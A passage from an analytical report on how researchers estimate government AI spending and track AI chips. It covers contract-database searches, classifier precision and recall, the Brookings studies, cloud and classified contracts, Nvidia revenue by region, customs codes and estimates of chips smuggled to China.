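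Government contract records have no code for AI purchases. Some product codes separate computing hardware from services, but a code for servers covers ordinary machines as well as those with AI chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that important technologies often span several industry codes. Researchers therefore rely mainly on the description in each record, which may be only a few abbreviated words.

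Of the two dollar fields, obligated value is the money the government has legally committed so far, and potential value is the most the contract could pay if the agency used every option and placed every possible order. In the example, the agency has committed $2 million and may later commit anywhere from nothing to another $13 million.

Contract records can have empty fields. In Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, 26.8% of the dollar values were missing. CSET found 54 contracts with DataRobot, a company that sells AI software, all from the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Defense had twice as many of these contracts, but Homeland Security's disclosed spending was seven times as high. Because Defense was more likely to leave out the amount, it may have spent more.

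### Keyword searches

The simplest method is to keep every contract whose description contains certain words. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has published three studies that search for only "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Bloomberg Government, which sells information about federal contracting, used more than 100 AI keywords for the figures in the 2021 AI Index.

A keyword search can pick up contracts that have little to do with AI. The 2021 AI Index warns that vendors may add fashionable keywords to their applications. The letters "AI" also appear inside words such as "maintenance", so the search must match whole words. Even then, "AI" can stand for avian influenza.

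Company names are another likely source of false matches. In the first of the three studies, Brookings' 2022 *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, only three vendors had more than five contracts: AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. AI Solutions had 56 with NASA alone. These companies may do some AI work, but the search probably found many of their contracts because their names contain "AI".

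The opposite error is missing AI purchases whose descriptions don't mention AI. A search for "AI" would not find an order for "GPU servers" or "machine learning support". Adding keywords reduces this problem but usually brings in more irrelevant contracts.

### Expert lists and trained classifiers

In a curated taxonomy, experts decide which terms, products and companies belong to a technology, then collect the matching contracts. CSET did this with Govini, a company that organises government contract data, and found 806 contracts from 2005 to partway through 2023 that explicitly mentioned AI or machine learning. They were worth $536 million, with over half of the money spent in 2022. CSET thinks this is probably an undercount because it leaves out broader analytic services in which AI is only one component.

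Experts can also search for products that a general AI keyword would miss. CSET found 827 contracts that mentioned Microsoft's Azure cloud, slightly more than the number that mentioned AI or machine learning. Searching for Azure tracks compute more closely, but agencies also use it for ordinary storage and software. Any contractor can supply Azure, so the vendor in the record may be a reseller, even though Microsoft operates the machines.

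The 2025 AI Index identifies AI contracts by combining a keyword search with a trained classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort text into categories. Its researchers began with a dictionary of AI terms, expanded it with Word2Vec (a program that finds words with similar uses), and checked the additions by hand. They searched the contracts for these terms, then used two language-processing models, BERTopic and DeBERTa, to score how likely each match was to be about AI. They manually reviewed the matches that scored below 20% and all the high-value ones.

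These checks can remove false matches, but they can't recover a contract that contains none of the dictionary's terms, because the models never score it. The World Bank avoided this limit by having OpenAI's GPT-5 classify 6,127,564 contracts from several countries. Its dataset, *AI Procurement Contracts*, contains 17,865 contracts that GPT-5 classified as AI. GPT-5 had only the recorded text, so it could not recognise a GPU order described as "IT equipment".

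Neither the AI Index's account of its method nor the World Bank's description of its dataset gives an error rate. Research on sorting purchases into general categories suggests that any error rate would need careful checking. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) examined 1.26 million labelled purchase lines from two US state governments and found no public benchmark for the task. After a random split into training and test sets, three in five test lines had matching text in the training set, so a classifier could score well on those lines by memorizing the text. In one dataset, conflicting labels affected 47.6% of the lines. If officials have put identical descriptions in different categories, no program that reads only the description can classify them all correctly.

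### Precision and recall

The share of contracts that a classifier labels correctly is a poor measure of its quality, because AI contracts are so rare. The World Bank's 17,865 AI contracts are 0.3% of the contracts that GPT-5 read. If that share is accurate, a program that labelled every contract "not AI" would be right about 99.7% of the time but would find no AI contracts. Wrongly labelling 1% of the other contracts as AI would add 61,000 false matches, more than three for every genuine one.

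Researchers use two other measures, which *Mining Healthcare Procurement Data Using Text Mining and Natural Language Processing* (2023) applies to medical purchases. For AI spending, they are:

precision = AI spending correctly found ÷ all spending found

recall = AI spending correctly found ÷ all AI spending

With both numbers, a researcher can correct the total:

estimated AI spending = spending found × precision ÷ recall

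Suppose a search finds $1.0 billion of contracts, with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.25. Of the money found, $0.8 billion is really for AI. That is a quarter of all AI spending, so the full amount is

$1.0 billion × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = $3.2 billion

The result depends heavily on recall. With the same precision, a recall of 0.5 would give $1.6 billion, and a recall of 0.1 would give $8 billion.

Precision is fairly easy to estimate, since a researcher can read a sample of the contracts the search found and count the mistakes. The healthcare researchers checked only precision, by having experts review their results from 20 tender notices. To estimate recall, someone must also read contracts that the search rejected. If AI contracts are 0.6% of the database and the search finds half of them, 1,000 rejected contracts will contain about three AI contracts. A sample of that size could easily contain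 one or six by chance, which would put estimated recall at 75% or 33% instead of the true 50%.

Even a good estimate of recall by number of contracts may be a poor estimate of recall by dollar value. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the average US AI contract at $1.17 million and the median at $150,000. A few large contracts therefore account for much of the money, and missing one of them can lower dollar recall more than missing dozens of typical ones.

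### Brookings' three studies

The Brookings studies use contracts collected by the company Leadership Connect. The second study is *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), and the third is *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026). The table uses the figures and dates from these two studies.

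| | 2022 study | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | October 2016 to January 2022 | January 2022 to September 2023 | September 2023 to March 2026 |
| New contracts | 472 | 489 | 1,743 |
| Obligated value | $261 million | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | $355 million | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |
| Potential ÷ obligated value | 1.4 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| Agencies with AI contracts | 17 | 23 | 28 |
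| Defense Department contracts | 254 | 657 | 1,319 |
| Defense share of potential value | 76% | 95% | 98.9% |

Larson and colleagues wrote that the Defense Department had grown "from 254 contracts to 657", but the 2024 study had only 489 new contracts. The 657 is most likely a running total for both studies, which had 961 contracts between them. If so, Defense signed 403 of the new ones, or 82%.

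The dollar figures for 2024 also appear to be running totals. Larson and colleagues describe an increase of more than $4.2 billion in potential value, which is the $4.56 billion total minus the earlier $355 million. The same subtraction for obligated value gives $414 million for the new contracts.

The 2026 figures, however, seem to cover only new contracts. NASA's count fell from 115 in the 2024 study to 71, and a running total cannot fall. Dawson, Denford and Desouza's separate summary of the results in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* also includes Defense's 1,319 contracts in the 1,743.

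Denford and colleagues report that obligated value rose 966%, or nearly elevenfold, between the last two studies, but they appear to have compared new contracts with a running total. Counting only new contracts in both studies gives a 17-fold increase, from $414 million to $7.2 billion.

Part of that increase comes from the longer period. The 2026 study covers about 30 months, while the 2024 study covers 20 months by the dates in the table but only 12 by the dates that Larson and colleagues gave. Depending on which dates are used for the 2024 study, new contracts rose from 24–41 a month to 58, and obligated value rose from $21–35 million a month to $240 million. Most of the growth in value came from larger contracts, as the average obligated value per contract rose from about $0.8 million to $4.1 million.

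The starting point is uncertain too. The original 2022 study counted 663 contracts, only 504 of them with a dollar value, and reported more than $1 billion of spending under NAICS 54. Two years later, Larson and colleagues put the same study's count at 472 contracts, with $219 million in obligated value and $311 million in potential value under that code. They did not explain the reduction.

### Why potential value grew so much faster

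Potential value rose from 1.4 times obligated value in the 2022 study to about 13 times in the 2026 study. The ratio was already about 10 for the new contracts in the 2024 study, so most of the increase had happened by September 2023.

A few giant contracts do not explain that first jump. Larson and colleagues found 226 new contracts with a maximum value of $15 million each and 25 with a maximum of $30 million:

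226 × $15 million + 25 × $30 million = $4.14 billion

About 98% of the potential value added in the 2024 study came from contracts with no money obligated yet. Larson and colleagues suggest that agencies had set these contracts up for future orders, with ceilings at the highest amount an official could sign for. If so, the ceilings reflect administrative limits more than planned spending.

The remaining figures are inconsistent. Only about $70 million of potential value is left for the other 238 new contracts, but these should account for all $414 million of new obligated value. A contract's obligated value shouldn't exceed its potential value, so at least one figure must be wrong or cover different contracts.

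The 1,743 contracts in the 2026 study have a total potential value of $91.8 billion, so some must have ceilings much higher than $30 million. If every ceiling were $30 million, the total would be $52 billion, which means at least $39 billion must come from the parts of ceilings above $30 million. Dawson and colleagues say that large firms such as Palantir, MITRE and Booz Allen Hamilton now dominate total contract value. Contracts that set a price for each order hold most of the potential value, according to Denford and colleagues, and an agency can stop ordering long before it reaches the ceiling.

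Adding up contract ceilings can also count the same money more than once. CSET describes a $9 billion Defense Department cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, that Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon share. If each company's record showed the full $9 billion, the four records would total $36 billion.

Measuring by potential value also exaggerates Defense's share of federal AI spending. The 98.9% in the 2026 study is a share of what agencies could spend. Stanford HAI, which counts obligated money, puts Defense at 73% of AI contract spending from 2013 to 2024, including some agreements outside the normal contracting rules. Deltek, which sells market research to contractors, puts Defense at 72% of obligations in *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025).

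An agency may add AI work to a contract that has been running for years, so the contract's total obligations can overstate AI spending. Stanford HAI counts only the obligations made after AI first appears in a contract's record, and adjusts for money that agencies later take back. If an agency obligated $90 million for ordinary IT services under a contract and then $10 million after adding an AI project, this method counts $10 million instead of $100 million.

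The annual figures for US AI contracts in the 2026 edition total $3.2 billion from 2013 to 2023, compared with $5.2 billion for the same years in the 2025 edition. The stricter method probably explains much of the difference, although the researchers also switched data sources from USAspending to FPDS.

European records often show only the maximum an agency could spend, because agencies there make many AI purchases through framework agreements. These agreements set the terms and a budget limit for later orders, and agencies seldom publish what they then spend. Stanford HAI estimates that the United Kingdom awarded $1.6 billion of AI contracts from 2013 to 2024. It presents European and US figures separately because the European figures measure awards and the US figures measure obligations.

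### How little the codes reveal about compute

Denford and colleagues report that NAICS codes 54 and 51 together account for 98% of federal AI spending, which suggests that agencies mostly buy expertise, software and other services. But the study gives the same dollar amounts for these codes as the 2024 study did: $1.93 billion and $2.20 billion of potential value for new contracts, or 98% of the $4.2 billion added by 2023. The percentage may therefore describe the older contracts and not the $91.8 billion. Denford and colleagues also say that many contracts had no industry code yet.

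Hardware was almost absent from the original 2022 study, in which manufacturing had only 16 awards, worth less than $7 million in total. Agencies may have bought more AI hardware than this suggests, because a search for "AI" misses servers if the contract description doesn't mention AI, and the code for a services contract doesn't show any chips the contractor buys or rents to do the work. Denford and colleagues say it is impossible to tell how much of the money goes to building data centres.

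A search for "AI" can miss a large amount of compute, as the $9 billion cloud contract shows. The contract gives the military access to capacity from four of the largest cloud companies. The Defense Department awarded it in December 2022, during the period covered by the 2024 study, but the study put the total potential value of all the contracts it counted up to that point at $4.6 billion, so it cannot have included this one at full value.

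The federal government would have been a small customer for chips even if all the spending in the 2026 study had gone to them. The study's total of $7.2 billion over 30 months averages about $2.9 billion a year, or 1.5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the year to January 2026.

### How far the totals differ

The table compares estimates of federal AI contract spending. All except Stanford HAI's cover either fiscal years, which begin in October, or periods the researchers chose.

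| Source | Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government, in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* | Fiscal 2020 | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Denford and colleagues, figure for the 2022 study | October 2016 to January 2022 | $0.26 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Stanford HAI | 2022 to 2024 | $1.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Deltek | Fiscal 2022 to 2024 | $5.6 billion | $1.9 billion |
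| Denford and colleagues, new contracts | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $2.9 billion |

Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Market Profile*, a more recent but undated summary, gives $8.4 billion for the last four full fiscal years, an average of $2.1 billion a year.

The choice of keywords can greatly change the result. Bloomberg Government searched for more than 100 terms and found $3.3 billion of AI contracts in fiscal 2019 and 2020. The Brookings search, which used a single term and its abbreviation, found $261 million over a period of more than five years that included those two.

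Deltek and Stanford HAI both use obligations from FPDS for nearly the same three years, but Deltek's total is almost three times as high. One possible reason is that they treat large IT contracts differently. Deltek attributes a peak in fiscal 2023 partly to orders under two Defense programmes, one of them for "Technology Synchronization of Business Operation Services". If AI is a small part of such an order, counting the whole order adds far more to the total than counting only the AI work. Deltek and Bloomberg Government sell their research to companies seeking government business, which may prefer a broad definition of the market.

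Estimates of growth also differ. Deltek found that yearly AI obligations rose 6% from fiscal 2022 to 2024, while Stanford HAI's figures for contracts rose about 19% from calendar 2022 to 2024. The Brookings studies found much faster growth. Most of it may have occurred in 2025 and early 2026, which the other two sources don't cover, or it may have come from agencies using the term "AI" in more contract descriptions.

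## What government contracts leave out

Keyword searches and classifiers can find an AI purchase only if it has a contract record of its own. The US government also gets compute and model access in ways that leave no record, or only one that names another company or shows a misleading amount. Some of these purchases are large compared with the $7.2 billion of AI obligations that Denford and colleagues found.

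### Cloud contracts

Military organisations buy cloud services by placing task orders under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a $9 billion contract that four cloud companies share. They had placed 205 orders by 2026, with a total lifecycle value of just over $7.2 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DISA’s Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access*. This figure matches Denford and colleagues' total by coincidence. AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* gives the value as $7 million, but that must be an error, because the average order would then be worth about $34,000 instead of $35 million.

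The orders cover much more than AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Canceled the Air Force’s $1.4B ‘Cloud One’ Contract* lists some of the systems that have to move to JWCC from the cancelled contract, including a command system for North American air defence, student records, and an app that tracks the vaccinations of military dogs. A $35 million order spent entirely on AI chips could rent 890 to 3,070 H100-equivalents for a year at the $1.30 to $4.50 an hour that other customers pay for each, but an order of the same size could also go entirely on storage.

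Cloud companies generally bill for actual use, so the details of that use are in their invoices. Buyers can also combine many uses in one order. In June 2026 the Navy put its cloud use under JWCC on a single task order per provider, according to DVIDS's *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders* (2026). It is also hard to tell how fast the military's use is growing. Perez's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders* gives a total of $3.9 billion as of the last fiscal year, but the later $7.2 billion may include future years of service that the earlier figure left out.

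*Cloud Computing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts federal spending on cloud contracts at over $10 billion a year, up from $2.3 billion a decade earlier. But when GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, assessed the records of 24 agencies in the Federal Procurement Data System, it found them too imprecise to add up and left the amounts out of its audit. Federal purchasing rules still don't define cloud computing. The government closed the database's website in February 2026 and moved the data to SAM.gov.

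MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract* reports that the Defense Department asked for bids in September 2026 on JWCC's larger successor, a contract worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years. Offers were due on 6 October, and officials had earlier projected an award between July and September 2027.

### Resellers and bundled software

The vendor named in a contract record may be a reseller, as with Azure. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, has an agreement with OpenAI that lets agencies buy access directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. GSA expected it to take effect on 1 October 2026. Three agencies using the same model could have contracts with three different companies.

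A developer's model can also reach the government inside another company's product. Anthropic's Claude models were among the few available on classified systems, largely through Palantir's Maven platform, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. In May 2025 the Defense Department raised the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion. The contract's value covers Palantir's own software as well as anything Palantir pays for models.

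Federal contractors have to report many of their subcontracts, and those reports could in principle fill this gap. But GAO has found problems with the completeness and accuracy of the subaward data on USAspending.

Agencies sometimes get AI without asking for it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not requested. A contract description written before the vendor offered the chatbot would probably not mention AI.

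### Research agreements

The Defense Department can pay for research and prototypes through "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from the normal procurement rules. In 2025 it used them to award four leading AI companies up to $200 million each. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the department initially obligated just under $2 million of OpenAI's award.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record for that award, also reproduces the department's announcement. The table compares them.

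| | Announcement, June 2025 | Record, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most the award could pay | $200,000,000 | $1,999,999 |
| Obligated | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million |
| End date | July 2026 | June 2027 |
| Place of work | Mainly the Washington area | Las Vegas |
| Industry code | Not given | Not reported |

The potential value in this record is only 1% of the announced ceiling, so a researcher adding up potential values would miss $198 million that the department said it might pay. The obligated amount is probably the better guide to what OpenAI had been promised under this agreement, but it doesn't cover OpenAI's other defence work. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows a separate $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command for "AI platform training", and that agreement has no industry code either.

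AI accounts for only a small part of spending through prototype agreements. The Defense Department obligated over $16 billion through these agreements in fiscal 2024, and GAO found that the department does not systematically track the standard contracts that follow from them. If the military buys a successful prototype under a standard contract, a researcher may be unable to link that contract to the original agreement. Agencies also report prototype agreements to USAspending inconsistently.

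The Air Force used another kind of agreement to develop a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. It worked through the Wright Brothers Institute, an intermediary that helps the military obtain technology from outside organisations. A search for contracts with AI developers would miss this project too.

### Classified purchases

Agencies do not report classified contracts to the public database, but some become known in other ways. In 2021, Microsoft formally protested when the National Security Agency chose Amazon for a cloud contract reportedly worth up to $10 billion, which could be more than all of JWCC. The agency chose Amazon again for the same contract in 2022.

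The audit offices see more than outside researchers do. GAO used the civilian agencies' public inventories to choose cases for its audit of AI purchases, but for the Defense Department it had to use a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities. JWCC covers work up to top secret. According to AFCEA, most of JWCC's workload is at the two levels the military uses for sensitive unclassified and secret information.

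Even when the government announces a classified deal, it may not give a price. In May 2026 the Defense Department said that eight companies would supply AI for its classified networks: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The department did not disclose what it was paying them, and some did not yet have formal contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). A source told the newspaper that Nvidia's deal was for its Nemotron AI models and did not include chips, so a payment to Nvidia may not be for hardware.

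Journalists have obtained some documents through the courts. The Intercept sued for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the records as showing an "intimate relationship".

### Model access for a dollar

In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Two weeks later, GSA (2025) announced a price of $0.47 per agency for Google's Gemini. Anthropic made a similar offer. If all 441 federal agencies had accepted the ChatGPT offer, they would have paid OpenAI $441 in total.

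GSA says its AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion and expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is $400 per employee, and about half of the $2.9 billion a year that Denford and colleagues' total implies for all federal AI contracts. The savings are probably higher than what the access was worth to agencies, since many would not have bought so much at the normal price. But the access would add almost nothing to a total based on spending.

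A GSA official told MeriTalk that the agency's discount programme, which also covers non-AI software, had cut spending by about 90% without much changing how people used the tools. If that is right, federal software spending could fall that far while the compute behind it stayed the same.

The nominal prices were temporary. In summer 2026 FedScoop reported that the three deals would expire the next month with no public plan to replace them, although it also quoted officials who expected new offers. GSA's new agreement with OpenAI lasts 27 months, has no minimum order, and charges agencies for each token at half the normal price. An agency that paid $1 in its first year might pay $500,000 in its second for the same use, and researchers could mistake this for rapid growth. The spending data should be more informative after that, as long as researchers allow for the 50% discount.

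### Supercomputers shared with companies

Governments can also provide land and power for a supercomputer and let companies pay for the machine. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy and AMD announced a $1 billion partnership to build two supercomputers, Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Reuters reported that the department would host the machines, the companies would provide them and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. Discovery is due for delivery in 2028.

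The $1 billion includes private money, so it is not the amount the government will pay. It also doesn't measure the value of the government's share of the computing power. That share depends on the terms of the partnership, and a normal purchase record would not show it.

Solstice, a larger machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory with Nvidia and Oracle, is to have 100,000 Blackwell chips, equal to roughly 250,000 H100s. At $43,000 each, Epoch AI's approximate price for a B300, the chips alone would cost about $4.3 billion, more than the government's AI obligations in an average year. Crediting all of Solstice to Oracle would overstate the compute Oracle can rent to customers, and crediting all of it to the government would overstate what public researchers can use.

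### Sovereign AI

"Sovereign AI" usually means AI infrastructure that a country builds at home to depend less on foreign companies. Nvidia uses the term for a line of business that it said brought in over $30 billion of revenue in the year to January 2026. If all of this was data-centre revenue, it made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre total.

Companies own most of these chips, although the name suggests that governments do. In October 2025, for example, Nvidia and the South Korean government announced plans for more than 260,000 GPUs. Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai were each to have about 50,000, and the internet company Naver about 60,000. The government planned to obtain up to 50,000, or 19%, and to deploy some of these through private cloud companies.

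A state can support such a project without buying compute, by providing subsidies, cheap loans, land or electricity. It may get the right to use some of the chips in return, or only hope that its companies become more competitive. Nvidia's $30 billion therefore measures sales to projects with a national purpose, and researchers need each project's ownership and contract terms to work out what the state controls. A government contract database would include only a small part of this revenue, and none from projects in which the state buys no compute.

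### How much the gaps matter

Agencies obligated the $7.2 billion that Denford and colleagues counted over about 30 months. That is only 7% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

Adding the missing purchases would make little difference. JWCC's orders, the ceiling of the Maven contract and the reported maximum of the National Security Agency's contract come to about $18.5 billion. Adding the $7.2 billion brings the total to $25.7 billion. That is 24% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in that quarter, even though these contracts run for years and pay for many things besides AI. Other classified contracts could raise the total, but they would have to be many times larger than the known ones to make the US government a major buyer of compute by world standards.

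The gaps therefore make it much harder to measure how much AI the government uses, but only slightly harder to estimate who holds the world's chips. Most government compute is also on machines that cloud companies own, so estimates based on chip sales already count it under those companies' names.

### Finding out which vendors a military depends on

Contract records may be more useful for identifying vendors than for measuring compute, because even a contract with a doubtful dollar value usually names the company that signed it. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is a test of how well the records identify vendors.

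Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Defense Department then declared the company a supply chain risk, and the government told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court.

Before the dispute, the announced contracts gave no sign that the military relied on Anthropic more than on other AI developers. Four developers had contracts with the same $200 million ceiling, but Claude was one of the few models that people on classified systems could use. The designation was public by the beginning of May, but in September the department was still moving its classified work from Claude to other models and hoped to finish by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

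The records were a better guide to Palantir, which supplied the platform. It is one of the firms that dominate federal AI contracts by value in the 2026 Brookings data, and the military does seem to depend on it. The records also correctly identify the four cloud companies behind JWCC. But they did not show the military's dependence on Anthropic, because its models came inside Palantir's product and because spending is a poor measure of how hard a supplier is to replace. To find that dependence, a researcher would have needed to know which models had permission to run on classified networks.

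After the dispute, the Defense Department's chief technology officer said the department wanted to work with a wider range of companies. The list of eight companies from May suggests it now has more alternatives, but several of them could still depend on the same data centres or chips.

### Contract data in the UK and the EU

American records show the money committed under each order fairly well, but they seldom include the contract itself. The UK publishes more of its contracts. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, public bodies must publish notices at several stages of a purchase, and central government must generally publish a copy of any contract worth more than £5 million. Public bodies can remove commercially sensitive details, and the rules exempt many contracts that involve national security.

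UK government departments also publish lists of their payments above £25,000. Unlike a framework agreement, these lists show what a department paid a supplier. But they are separate from the contract notices, and a payment to Amazon or a reseller doesn't show whether the department was renting AI chips.

EU countries publish notices for larger contracts in a shared database, Tenders Electronic Daily. For central governments, the threshold for most goods and services is about €140,000. The EU's 2014 procurement directive does not require a separate award notice for each order under a framework agreement, which helps explain why European records often give only the agreement's maximum value. They also may not show which agencies used the agreement, although some national databases have more detail.

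## Following chips across borders

A sale of AI chips can involve four locations: the buyer's headquarters, the billing address, the shipping address, and the data centre where the chips end up. These can all be in different countries, and the company that uses the chips may be based in yet another. In an invented example, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company orders servers from a Taiwanese builder. The builder buys the chips from Nvidia and ships the finished servers to a data centre in Malaysia.

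| Record | Country it gives |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue by customer headquarters | Taiwan |
| Server builder's revenue by billing address | Singapore |
| Taiwan's exports by destination | Malaysia |
| Chip ownership by parent company | China |

All four entries are correct, but anyone who relied on Nvidia's figure alone would not learn that either Malaysia or China was involved.

### Headquarters and billing addresses

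Nvidia reports its revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered. In the quarter to April 2026, customers based in the United States provided $63.8 billion of its $81.6 billion total, and customers based in China and Hong Kong provided $4.55 billion. The chips may be installed in other countries. Nvidia counts a sale to an American cloud company as American revenue even if the chips go to a data centre in Europe. Sales to a Taiwanese server builder are likewise Taiwanese revenue, even if all its servers go to Texas.

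The Chinese figure is particularly hard to interpret. Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre products to China that quarter, and had no revenue yet from H200 chips under the licences the US government began granting in February. The $4.55 billion must therefore have paid for other products or for chips that went to other countries. Nvidia's Edge Computing business, which covers products such as PCs, game consoles and robots, had revenue of only $6.4 billion worldwide. Even if Chinese customers had bought half of that, about $1.4 billion would remain, which could include networking equipment or servers for data centres outside China.

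Nvidia reported revenue by customers' billing addresses until the autumn of 2025, when it switched to the location of their headquarters and recalculated earlier years. The table compares its original figures for the year to January 2025 with the recalculated ones.

| | By billing address | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Included in "Other" |
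| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China and Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

Nvidia's revenue from China is 46% higher when sales are assigned by customers' headquarters, but this way of counting doesn't change where the chips are. Singapore seemed to be Nvidia's second-largest market because many customers had their invoices sent there. Nvidia said at the time that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of its revenue.

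### Customs codes and re-exports

Customs data come closer to showing where the chips are. Customs agencies classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes whose first six digits mean the same thing in every country that uses it. No six-digit code is reserved for AI chips or AI servers. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses 854231 (processors and controllers) to represent AI chips and 847180 (certain computer units) to represent servers. Many AI servers also ship under 847150 (processing units), and many circuit boards ship under 847330 (computer parts).

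Of the two codes that OEC BotMarket chose, one overcounts AI hardware and the other undercounts it. World imports of processors and controllers were $304 billion in 2023, five times Nvidia's total revenue for almost the same year, because the code also covers the processors in phones, cars and washing machines. Imports under the server code were $35 billion, less than Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $47.5 billion, so much of the AI hardware must have crossed borders under other codes.

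A broader set of codes includes more unrelated goods. Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion* reports on a study in which AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Nearly half of these imports were electrical equipment, networking parts, cooling systems and specialty materials. Such a total may be a reasonable measure of the cost of building data centres, but it can't be converted to a number of chips.

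Re-exports cause a different error. Suppose eight chips worth $320,000 go from Taiwan to Mexico, where a factory builds them into a server that an American cloud company buys for $400,000. Adding up every country's imports gives $720,000 for one $400,000 server. Subtracting Mexico's exports from its imports gives minus $80,000, although Mexico has neither gained nor lost any chips. To know where chips stay, researchers have to estimate how many each country passes on.

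Epoch AI has tried to track AI chips worldwide. Its *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database, first published in October 2026, that combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. According to the database, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives Epoch's figures by year. The US share was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, so counting chips instead of computing power would nearly double its share.

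US-based customers also provided 78% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, but this matches Epoch's figure largely by coincidence. Nvidia's percentage includes sales for American companies' data centres abroad, which offsets its omission of servers that Taiwanese builders delivered to the United States.

### Comparing two countries' records

Customs data can also reveal trade that one side did not declare. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with smuggling. That sum would buy 128,000 to 178,000 H100-equivalents at $18,000 to $25,000 each, roughly the price range in known cases.

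Such a gap can have innocent causes. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made but exports by where they are going. If a Malaysian-built server reached China through Hong Kong, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Hong Kong. The two countries may also put the same machine under different codes, and some of the servers may not have contained AI chips. But the comparison could also miss some chips, because it covers only one route and only goods that Chinese customs officials recorded.

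A sudden rise in trade is weaker evidence than a mismatch. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier. The Taiwanese figures are consistent with buyers filling new Malaysian data centres, stocking up before a US export rule took effect, or sending the machines on to China.

### Official sales to China

Epoch AI's median estimate is that customers in mainland China have bought 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia through official channels since 2022. Epoch AI bases this mainly on revenue from the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market. It also assumes that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first US controls in October 2022. Nvidia has apparently never published separate revenue for the A800 and H800, so Epoch AI uses Chinese customers' total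 purchases to infer how many of these chips they bought.

The H20 accounts for more than half of the 400,000. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the US restrictions of April 2025, but these had only about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s. Official purchases then largely stopped. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper.

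An estimate based on Nvidia's revenue by customer headquarters would be much higher. Customers based in China and Hong Kong provided $57 billion over the three years to January 2026. At about $25,000 per H100, that would buy 2.3 million H100-equivalents, almost six times Epoch's estimate. But much of the money was spent on gaming products, networking, slower chips or equipment for other countries.

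### Estimating smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. This is higher than the median estimate for official purchases, but the range extends below that figure, so either route may have supplied more of China's Nvidia compute.

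Epoch makes two estimates of the same quantity and combines them. The first is based on diversion, meaning chips that left the legal supply chain. Epoch collected allegations from indictments and press investigations that add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and then made two adjustments:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

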